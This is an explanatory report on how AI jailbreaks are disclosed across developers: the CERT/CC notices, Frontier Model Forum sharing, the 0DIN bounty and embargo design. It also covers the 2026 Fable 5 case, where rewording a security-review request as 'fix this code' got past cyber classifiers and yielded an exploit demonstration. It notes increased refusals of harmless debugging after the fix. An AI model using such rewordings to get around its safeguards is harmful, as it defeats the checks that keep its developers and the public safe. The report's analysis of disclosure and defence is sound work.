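Dave Kuszmar, who reported one of the two jailbreaks in the April 2025 notice, had already reported one through CERT/CC. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), published on 30 January, concerned a jailbreak of a single OpenAI model. That notice, written by Cullen, includes a reply in which OpenAI thanked the finder and said it was constantly working to make its models resist jailbreaks while keeping them useful.

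The second case had many more recipients. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 25 April 2025) covers one jailbreak reported by Kuszmar and another by Jacob Liddle. Kuszmar's worked on the products of eight companies, and Liddle's on all of those except Meta's.

| Company | Product | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication | Published reply |
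|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Google | Gemini | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | Mistral's chatbot | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March: a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability |
| Meta | Meta AI | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | Copilot | No entry | – | No entry |

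Of the seven companies, only the Chinese one has a published reply, although a US government agency sponsors CERT/CC's notices. CERT/CC states in the notice that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and had changed their services to stop the jailbreaks. Some companies may have written to CERT/CC without wanting their words published. Readers can't tell from the notice which companies made changes.

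The status labels CERT/CC gives each company for each flaw don't help. Every entry is "Unknown" except DeepSeek's "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak. The labels suit software, where a vendor can check whether its product contains the faulty component. No label obviously fits a company whose chatbot complies with a prompt on some attempts and refuses it on others.

CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report. Five companies had slightly more than that, but X had 17 days, and the notice gives no reason for X's late start. If CERT/CC had allowed X the full 45 days from 8 April, it would have published on 23 May, and the other five would have had 78 days.

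CERT/CC can decline a case, and a company can ignore CERT/CC, whose only real means of pressure is publication. CERT/CC rated the two jailbreaks as low severity on their own but argued that they were risky because they worked on so many services. Its notice outlined each method in a few sentences without printing the prompts, so readers learned roughly how the attacks worked before most of the companies had publicly mentioned a fix.

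Still, no single company could keep the finding quiet, and the finders did not have to look up seven contact addresses. This route is underused partly because many AI researchers don't know about it. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less aware of coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts were.

### Developers tell one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for AI safety. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about risks from advanced models. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are piloting the agreement, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

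The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws in models, with jailbreaks among the examples
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks

A company receiving information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving its safeguards, testing its models and planning for incidents. Presumably a member could not use a rival's jailbreak in its advertising. The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that the teams who build defences receive material they can act on.

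If all members used the agreement fully, a jailbreak reported to one would reach the other five without further work by the finder, which would solve much of the finder's problem. This could work even when an NDA binds the finder, since Anthropic's terms let the company share whatever bounty participants submit. Anthropic could then warn Google while the finder stayed silent, and the finder might never learn of the warning.

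Sharing is voluntary, however, and a member that passes on a jailbreak of its own model tells its competitors where it is weak. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies share less when they fear competitive disadvantage, legal liability or penalties from regulators. A member also has to either test whether a jailbreak works on other companies' models before sharing it or send every jailbreak and leave the others to check. The Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, might eventually help members agree on which ones are worth sending.

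Little public information exists about actual use. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories", and that the Forum had used shared material to prepare guidance on risky biology and cyber prompts. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member firms. Neither publication gives the number of jailbreaks shared, how long sharing took, or an example of a safeguard that changed as a result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had described the details of implementation and use as unclear.

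The most specific use of the Forum to reach the press concerns model copying rather than jailbreaks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, from April 2026, reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect competitors who train copies on the answers of American models. OpenAI confirmed its part in this. The companies argue that copies may lack safeguards, so there is a safety case for the work, but they are also protecting their revenue. Their cooperation shows that rivals can work together through the Forum when the same behaviour harms all of them. The published evidence doesn't show whether they are as prompt to share a jailbreak that embarrasses only the sender.

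Keeping the content secret makes sense, because a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers and members would share less if they expected what they shared to be published. But the Forum could publish how many jailbreaks members passed on in a year and the typical delay without helping anyone attack a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much members use the channel.

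The agreement is also limited to Forum members, which include five of the eight companies in CERT/CC's 2025 notice but not DeepSeek, Mistral or X. It therefore leaves out Grok, the model on which FAR.AI found the most universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other advanced AI companies, and in May it was still working on the expansion.

### 0DIN buys the finding

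0DIN (0Day Investigative Network) is a bounty program run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. It pays for flaws in widely used generative models from any developer, then contacts the companies concerned. Under its terms of 2 October 2026, rewards run from $500 to $15,000. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's safeguards, but the terms allow such flaws to be rated "high" severity, which pays up to $5,000.

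This is much less than the $35,000 or $50,000 offered for a universal biology jailbreak. But 0DIN doesn't require an application with a research record, and it considers jailbreaks in many subjects. The finder first submits a short summary naming the affected models. 0DIN aims to reply within three business days, saying whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it might pay. The finder can wait for that reply before deciding whether to share the details. 0DIN tries to validate the full report within two weeks.

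Once 0DIN and the finder have a contract, 0DIN tries to reach the affected company. It looks for a published security contact and, if there isn't one, tries standard addresses such as security@ and info@. The company first gets an overview and must opt in to receive the full report. A developer that doesn't read the message or doesn't opt in never sees the prompt. Finders who contact developers directly face the same problem, although a message from Mozilla probably gets more attention than one from a stranger.

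0DIN's publication rules depend on where the flaw is. If it is in an application, a company that responds gets up to 120 days to fix it. If three attempts to contact the company over two weeks reach nobody, 0DIN publishes within 30 days. Flaws in the models themselves, including jailbreaks, have no deadline. 0DIN publishes when it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models, and the finder must keep the details confidential until then. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, the slowest company to fix it could in effect set the publication date.

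A finder also can't easily combine 0DIN with the other routes. 0DIN accepts only flaws that nobody has reported or made public, so a jailbreak already reported to one developer may no longer qualify. A finder who sells to 0DIN first promises to keep the details confidential and has to trust 0DIN to warn everyone else.

0DIN also has a commercial interest in new jailbreaks, because they make its products more useful. It offers a scanner that checks AI systems for known weaknesses and a feed of information about emerging ones. The bounty terms let Mozilla use all submissions and don't rule out a customer learning of a weakness before the developer does. That isn't evidence that it happens, but a finder who cares who is warned first should ask.

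0DIN's site index lists 31 published disclosures, and 29 have "Multiple Model" in the title. This suggests that the flaws 0DIN publishes seldom affect only one model. But the label may cover several models from one company, so the figure doesn't show how many jailbreaks work across developers.

0DIN also has a working answer to one of Google's objections to paying for jailbreaks, that nobody can tell when two of them are the same. When duplicates of at least medium severity arrive within seven days of each other, the finders split the reward. 0DIN still has to judge whether two reports describe the same flaw, but the second finder loses less if that judgement is wrong.

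### Why one embargo date fits badly

With all four routes, someone eventually has to decide when the finder may publish. CERT/CC staff designed the Vultron protocol for software cases that involve many vendors. It avoids treating a flaw as simply fixed or unfixed.

Vultron tracks each vendor's state separately as the vendor learns of the flaw, prepares a fix and deploys it, in that order. A separate state for the whole case covers whether the public knows about the flaw, whether a working attack is public, and whether attackers are already using it. The case state can change at any time, whatever stage the vendors have reached, and any change affects all of them at once.

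Suppose a jailbreak works on models from developers A, B and C. A coordinator tells all three on 1 March and sets publication for 15 April, 45 days later. A has strong safety classifiers and can update them quickly. B has weaker classifiers and needs a month. C has no classifiers and relies on the model's own refusals, so it has to retrain the model, which takes 120 days.

| Date | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | The case |
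|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Informed | Informed | Informed | Secret |
| 5 March | Fix deployed | Informed | Informed | Secret |
| 31 March | Fix deployed | Fix deployed | Informed | Secret |
| 15 April | Fix deployed | Fix deployed | Informed | Planned publication |
| 29 June | Fix deployed | Fix deployed | Fix deployed | All three fixed |

If the coordinator publishes the prompt on 15 April, anyone can use it on C's model for the next 75 days. If everyone waits until 29 June, the finder stays silent for almost four months after A has dealt with the problem. Developers outside the group, whose models may have the same weakness, hear nothing in that time.

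Waiting doesn't keep C's users safe either, because somebody else may find the jailbreak. If the chance of that is 20% in any 30 days, it would be 28% by 15 April (1 − 0.8^1.5) and 59% by 29 June (1 − 0.8^4). The 20% is invented, but simple public techniques can find jailbreaks in some models, so a low figure would be hard to defend. If attackers start using the prompt in May, secrecy would then mostly keep defenders uninformed, and the coordinator would have good reason to publish a warning even though C has no fix.

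The coordinator could publish in two steps. On 15 April it could announce that the jailbreak exists, describe it in general terms and confirm that A and B have blocked it. It could hold back the prompt until C is ready or a final date passes. But attackers could use the list of fixed products to work out where else to look. Leaving out the names would avoid this, though A and B would then get no credit for acting quickly and C's customers wouldn't learn that they should be careful.

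KRACK raised a similar problem when OpenBSD released its fix early. An early fix to a hosted chatbot reveals less, because outsiders can't read a classifier update as they can a software patch. But people already using the jailbreak will notice that it has stopped working on A's model and may try it on C's.

Vultron's states need adjusting for AI models. A software vendor may have a fix ready for months before its customers install it, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can deploy a fix for every user at once. In Vultron, a vendor also never returns to an earlier state. A jailbreak that one version of a model blocks may work on the next version, so a developer would sometimes have to move back from "fix deployed" to "informed".

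Developers would also have to agree on what counts as a fix. If an update cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 2%, one developer might call it fixed and another might not, since an attacker can keep trying. A coordinator who recorded both answers in the same column would give the public a false comparison.

### Models that anyone can download

In the example, C eventually deploys its fix to all its users. It couldn't do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. C could publish an improved version, but it couldn't recall or alter copies people had already downloaded.

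Unpatched routers are a milder form of this problem because most router owners would want the patch if they knew about it. Someone who has downloaded a model to get forbidden answers wants the old version. They may not even need a jailbreak, because anyone with the parameters and some skill can train the model further until it stops refusing.

A report about an open-weight model is therefore mostly useful to companies that offer the model to the public through their own products. They can add a filter or move to the improved version. FIRST calls these companies downstream vendors, but the developer may not know who they are, because people can download a model without saying how they will use it. Twitter had the same difficulty after its bias contest in 2021.

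Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have all released models for download, and CERT/CC's notice named a chatbot from each of them. Each could change its chatbot within days while older copies of its models kept running elsewhere. A coordinator would do better to record the status of the hosted service and the released model separately, because a single status for the company would hide this difference.

An embargo that lasts until every copy is fixed would never end if one of the affected models were open-weight. 0DIN's test is whether a flaw still materially affects mainstream models, so an embargo can end as people gradually move to newer ones. But the test sets no end date, and an old model can stay popular for a long time.

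Basing the embargo on the services that developers can still change would be more practical. If a jailbreak works only on downloadable models, secrecy mainly gives the companies that host them time to add a filter, and a few weeks might be enough. If it also works on ChatGPT or Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic need time to respond, and their progress is a better guide to the publication date than whether downloaded copies are still vulnerable, since nobody can recall those.

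## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

In June 2026, a jailbreak report on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the US government within two days of the model's release, and a day later the model was offline worldwide. The people who found the jailbreak worked for Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

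### Release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company offered it only to selected partners for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block cybersecurity requests. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government the release date several times and that the government did not object.

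Researchers at Amazon started testing the safeguards that week and found a way past them. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss another subject. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

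Accounts of how Friday began differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received the warning in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time and had 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat," with no details given. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

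The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any foreign national. US export rules can treat giving a technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

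### Did Anthropic hear first?

Anthropic probably received the report before the government did, but the date is not public. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic and that Jassy made his calls afterward. They attribute their account of the calls to two people familiar with Amazon but give no source for the notification. Three days earlier, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Fix this code*, also in Fortune, that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

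Anthropic's account fits the sequence of events that Herrera and Nolan describe. On the evening of the shutdown, the company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Yet it had already reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the directive. That report must have come from a source other than the government, and Amazon is the obvious candidate. Anthropic's later timeline omits the date the company received it.

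Even if Anthropic heard about the findings first, it had them for at most two days before Jassy raised them with officials, assuming Amazon's tests started after the public release.

Amazon's reason for running the tests is also unclear. According to Nolan, a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. If officials did ask, Jassy was responding to their request rather than bypassing Anthropic.

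### Eighteen days of controls

On Saturday 13 June, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account of events on X. That day Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, held calls with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its policy chief. Quartz (2026) also reported that Trump had personally authorised the restriction.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington on Sunday. The next day security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised the letter, and nearly 150 people eventually signed it. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. Herrera and Nolan reported that by Thursday the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging future jailbreaks.

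The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who has also criticised NDAs. Anthropic sent her the paper privately and asked for her opinion, which she published on 14 June through her company, Luta Security, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

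The researchers collected open-source code with known vulnerabilities and wrote new code with vulnerabilities they planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Claude model, to "review the code for security issues". Fable 5 refused. When the researchers instead asked the models to "fix this code", the models produced patches. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether a patch works.

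A model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is weak. A script that tests a patch can also come close to an attack, since one way to test a patch is to try the attack it should block. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the company worried mainly about Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", short programs that show an attack works.

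Anthropic's first statement mentioned a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities but no exploit code. Its post of 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Some of the vulnerabilities were "previously known" only in the sense that the researchers had planted them, so the model could not have learned of them from public databases.

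### Four accounts of the dispute

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Sacks alleged Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as a minor risk and refused to fix it. Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal.

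| | The finding | Friday 12 June | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | A serious jailbreak from a trusted partner | Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model | Anthropic fixes it, and the controls end |
| Anthropic | A narrow bypass that gave routine defensive help | The government gave 90 minutes' notice and no details | Government may block unsafe models, under a fair statutory process |
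| CNAS | Severity still contested | Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and disable access | Government sets up a standing process for such reports |
| Moussouris | Ordinary defensive work and no real bypass | Lutnick issued a hasty, misguided order | Government lifts the controls and leaves the capability alone |

The administration and Anthropic may be giving different accounts of the same conversation. Someone familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that the reported jailbreak was "not a real issue". Anthropic may therefore have declined to promise a fix because it saw nothing to fix, and officials may have taken this as a refusal to fix a real flaw. The 90-minute deadline made this worse. Anthropic later spent about two weeks reviewing the report and training a new classifier with the government, so the only way to comply that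 Friday afternoon was to withdraw the model.

CNAS published its account on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and took no side on severity. Its description of Friday is closer to the administration's, but it cites no evidence about what Amodei said.

Moussouris appears to be the only outsider who read the paper, so she has the best technical information of any of them. She helped write the international standards on handling vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her, and an administration source told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". Moussouris says the other signers of the open letter had not read the paper, so they were vouching only for the general value of such models to defenders.

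Officials also had reasons to distrust Anthropic that were unrelated to Amazon's findings. The White House said they had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off a telecommunications firm's access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti's source said that suspected access to Mythos by a China-linked group contributed to the order, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

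The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, while Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether national security was the real motive. It seems likely that the jailbreak report triggered a decision that some officials were already arguing for. They might have handled the same report about a company they trusted with a few phone calls.

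### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence that the jailbreak was minor is a test of other models. It reports that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the one exploit demonstration. The eight models it names include Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model released in 2025.

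This is good evidence about harm, because an attacker who wanted those particular results could have got them from several other products. Anthropic said on 12 June that the others needed no bypass. The open letter also lists GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi K2.7 as capable of similar reviews. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic.

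The test is much weaker evidence of whether the safeguard worked. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems, then did so when the researchers changed a few words. The minor results are reassuring, but the developer still needs to know what else the same rewording can get the model to do.

Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, citing as evidence that other models could match Amazon's results. But those results involved vulnerabilities easy enough for weaker models, so they can't show whether the technique would also work on harder ones. Nothing in the wording of the request obviously limits it to easy cases. One test would be to give Fable 5 code containing vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, and ask it to "fix this code". If Fable 5 repaired them, the bypass would expose the ability that Anthropic meant to withhold, but if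 the classifiers intervened, the company's description of a narrow jailbreak would hold up.

Anthropic does not give the number of vulnerabilities or attempts either. "Could identify" covers both a model that succeeds every time and one that succeeds once in 50 tries, a difference that matters to an attacker searching a large program. Anthropic also does not name any outside group that repeated the comparison.

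Anthropic explained that the bypass was minor by pointing to a "safety margin". Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still yields nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and said that every jailbreak reported so far was minor. The design is sensible and makes some leaks tolerable. But Anthropic's own illustration lists finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests, which it considers riskier than those in the margin, and the exploit demonstration went beyond finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic does allow that minor jailbreaks sometimes reach ambiguous behaviour. What counts as minor is therefore Anthropic's judgement, and nobody outside the company had agreed to it beforehand.

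The administration's complaint that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway is true but proves little, because recalling every model with a known narrow jailbreak would mean recalling most models. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. CNAS notes that, according to the model's documentation, the UK's AI Security Institute had already produced a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintains that no tester found a universal jailbreak.

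### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through may include information too vague to help an attacker. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

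In Anthropic's own test, Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so someone who repeats Amazon's request may still get a useful answer from this weaker model unless its own safeguards intervene. The fix is consistent with aiming only to keep Mythos-level ability away from attackers, but it removed little of what Amazon's researchers had obtained.

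The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic does not say how it counted cases or how the classifier handles variations of it. A persistent user could still get past a filter that misses 1% of attempts. But Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to look for misuse, and dozens of blocked requests in a row should stand out.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware confirms that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. The verdict comes from the company under review, without figures on what CAISI tried or how often it succeeded. If CAISI also found the original safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why the same department had to keep the model offline for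 18 days, though the tests may have changed officials' minds.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. In July, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had happened, because defenders do routine debugging every day and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She was right that the fix would make the model less useful to defenders, but neither she nor Anthropic has said how many more requests are refused. Her one example of an absurd refusal, a question about bee flatulence, concerns the biology filter rather than the new classifier.

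### The missing steps of coordinated disclosure

The case followed parts of the ordinary disclosure process. The finder apparently told the developer first, and the developer checked the technical claim within days and later deployed a fix. The fix was quick by software standards. CERT/CC's usual 45 days, counted from Jassy's call on 11 June, would have ended on 26 July, and Fable 5 returned with its new classifier on 1 July. During an ordinary embargo, however, the model would have stayed available with the bypass open, and the administration was unwilling to accept that.

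No agreed scale existed for rating a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic says this leaves developers unsure which findings to fix first and governments unsure when to act, and it has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A shared scale would have forced the two sides to say whether they disagreed about how much the jailbreak would help an attacker, how easy it was to use, or how likely it was that a worse flaw lay behind it. It would not have removed the distrust over Mythos access, and officials who had already threatened export controls might have given the report a higher score.

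No published account mentions an embargo. On the night of the shutdown, 19 days before the fixed version appeared, Anthropic described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Moussouris published the exact words two days later. These disclosures probably did little damage, because Fable 5 was offline and other models reportedly answered the same request without a trick. An embargo normally runs while customers keep using the product, but in this case they had already lost access to it.

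Telling the government did not in itself break the norms of disclosure, since software researchers regularly report to government-backed bodies such as CERT/CC. But CERT/CC can't order a vendor to withdraw a product. Jassy's report went to officials who could, and they used that power about a day later. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warning that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. The order could also make finders hesitate to report a bug, if a report meant to get it fixed can shut down a supplier they depend on.

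A neutral coordinator might have helped most, because everyone who handled the report had a stake in it. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and offered its models to cloud customers. The government was both Anthropic's regulator and its opponent in court, and Anthropic picked its own reviewer. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum's pilot for sharing jailbreaks, but Anthropic did not mention the pilot in its two public statements on the case. The government was setting up its own vulnerability clearinghouse under an executive order of 2 June, and Axios reported that it would probably sort jailbreak reports, but it was not ready in time.

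CERT/CC could have asked a second expert to read the paper and published Anthropic's objections alongside the finding, as it did with DeepSeek's objections in 2025. It could not have stopped the Commerce Secretary from issuing an order, but a dated list of notifications, like the one in its 2025 notice, would have established how long Anthropic had the report before the White House heard about it.

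## Scoring how serious a jailbreak is, July 2026

Anthropic and the US government argued about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was without a common measure of severity. Anthropic outlined four criteria for grading jailbreaks when it announced the model's return on 30 June, and in July it published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Anthropic modelled the scale on CVSS, the severity score for software vulnerabilities, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its joint project on cyber defence.

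### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already give the attacker the same result | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
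| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

"Existing tools" include vulnerability scanners, public collections of attack code and other AI models that anyone can use. The capability gain score goes up to 4, and Anthropic lowers it when the jailbreak produces many wrong answers along with the right ones. If a model lists 40 suspected vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick them out, or at least an automatic way to test all 40.

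Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill in prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes a specialist weeks of prompting but produces an attack no other tool could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A one-line prompt that produces slightly more than a beginner's tutorial would score low on capability gain and high on ease of weaponization.

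Breadth matters partly because most attacks have several steps, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator access and moving to other machines. A jailbreak that works on many tasks is more likely to help with every step.

Anthropic adds the four scores and uses the total to assign one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "Informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means three, a critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a low one. If it means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious. Neither figure is official, because Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit".

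There are two exceptions to the simple sum. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Without this rule, a prompt that got Fable 5 to explain famous old vulnerabilities could score high on the other three axes, because it would work for many vulnerabilities, need no skill and be easy to find online. Its total would then be high even though anyone could get the same information from a search engine.

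The other exception is that Anthropic can raise the level afterwards but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something severe enough to need a response on its own, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Or it may combine with other unfixed findings into something materially worse. The rule prevents a developer from lowering a score because it is embarrassing, but it also prevents anyone from correcting a score that is too high.

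### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic's main worked example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which many Java programs use to log events. If an attacker got certain text into the log, for instance by typing it into a login box, Log4j could fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The flaw became public in December 2021.

In the example, three imaginary jailbreaks each get a model to find Log4Shell. Two happen in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. The model therefore gives the attacker something unavailable elsewhere, so the capability gain is high and the other three axes matter.

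Under Anthropic's rule, a technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth. This could lower the total for a jailbreak that exposed one of the worst software flaws in years. The power to raise the level seems designed for such cases, since Log4Shell, disclosed in 2021, was the kind of vulnerability that Anthropic gives as a reason to use it.

The remaining jailbreak happens today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. Its capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops at CJS-0, regardless of how broad, easy or well known the technique is. The model does the same thing in all three cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

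The scale therefore measures what a jailbreak adds, not how dangerous the vulnerability is. A company that still runs an unpatched copy of Log4j is in serious danger, but attackers don't need a jailbroken model to find it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) noted in February that a capability considered advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice.

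One consequence is that a score needs a date, because a CJS-3 from 2026 might be a CJS-0 two years later. Another is that a competitor can lower the score. If a company released an unsafeguarded model that could find the same vulnerabilities as a jailbroken Fable 5, the jailbreak would drop to CJS-0 even though Anthropic had changed nothing. This is reasonable as a measure of added harm, since attackers would use the other model, but it lets the least careful developer set the baseline for everyone else.

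Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are harder to score. Suppose the same prompt jailbreaks Fable 5 and a competitor's equally capable model. If the competitor's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool, each company could call the jailbreak harmless by pointing to the other's model. Anthropic's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which doesn't settle whether a jailbroken model counts.

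The breadth axis counts tasks, so it doesn't measure how many companies a jailbreak affects. When CERT/CC published its notice on two jailbreaks in April 2025, its main reason for concern was the number of affected services. The 0-to-10 score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* does account for how many vendors and models are affected.

### Amazon's finding on the scale

In the same July post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups to explain what Fable 5's classifiers should block:

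- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of a power grid, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, are legitimate only with permission. Anthropic blocks them until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The classifiers should allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction as a precaution.
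- Benign uses include debugging and fixing simple or known vulnerabilities.

Amazon's researchers got their results with the benign-sounding request to "fix this code". Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. Writing exploits is on the high-risk list, however, whether or not other models can do it, so Anthropic can mean to block an output that it scores as informational. Both positions are defensible, since a classifier has to decide before anyone has compared the result with other tools. But an official who saw only the high-risk list could get a very different impression from one who saw only the severity scale.

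Amazon's researchers had tried only easy vulnerabilities, and the definitions of the four axes don't require a developer to test harder ones before scoring a jailbreak zero. If only easy targets have been tested, "unknown" would be a more accurate score than zero.

### Publishing a jailbreak raises its score

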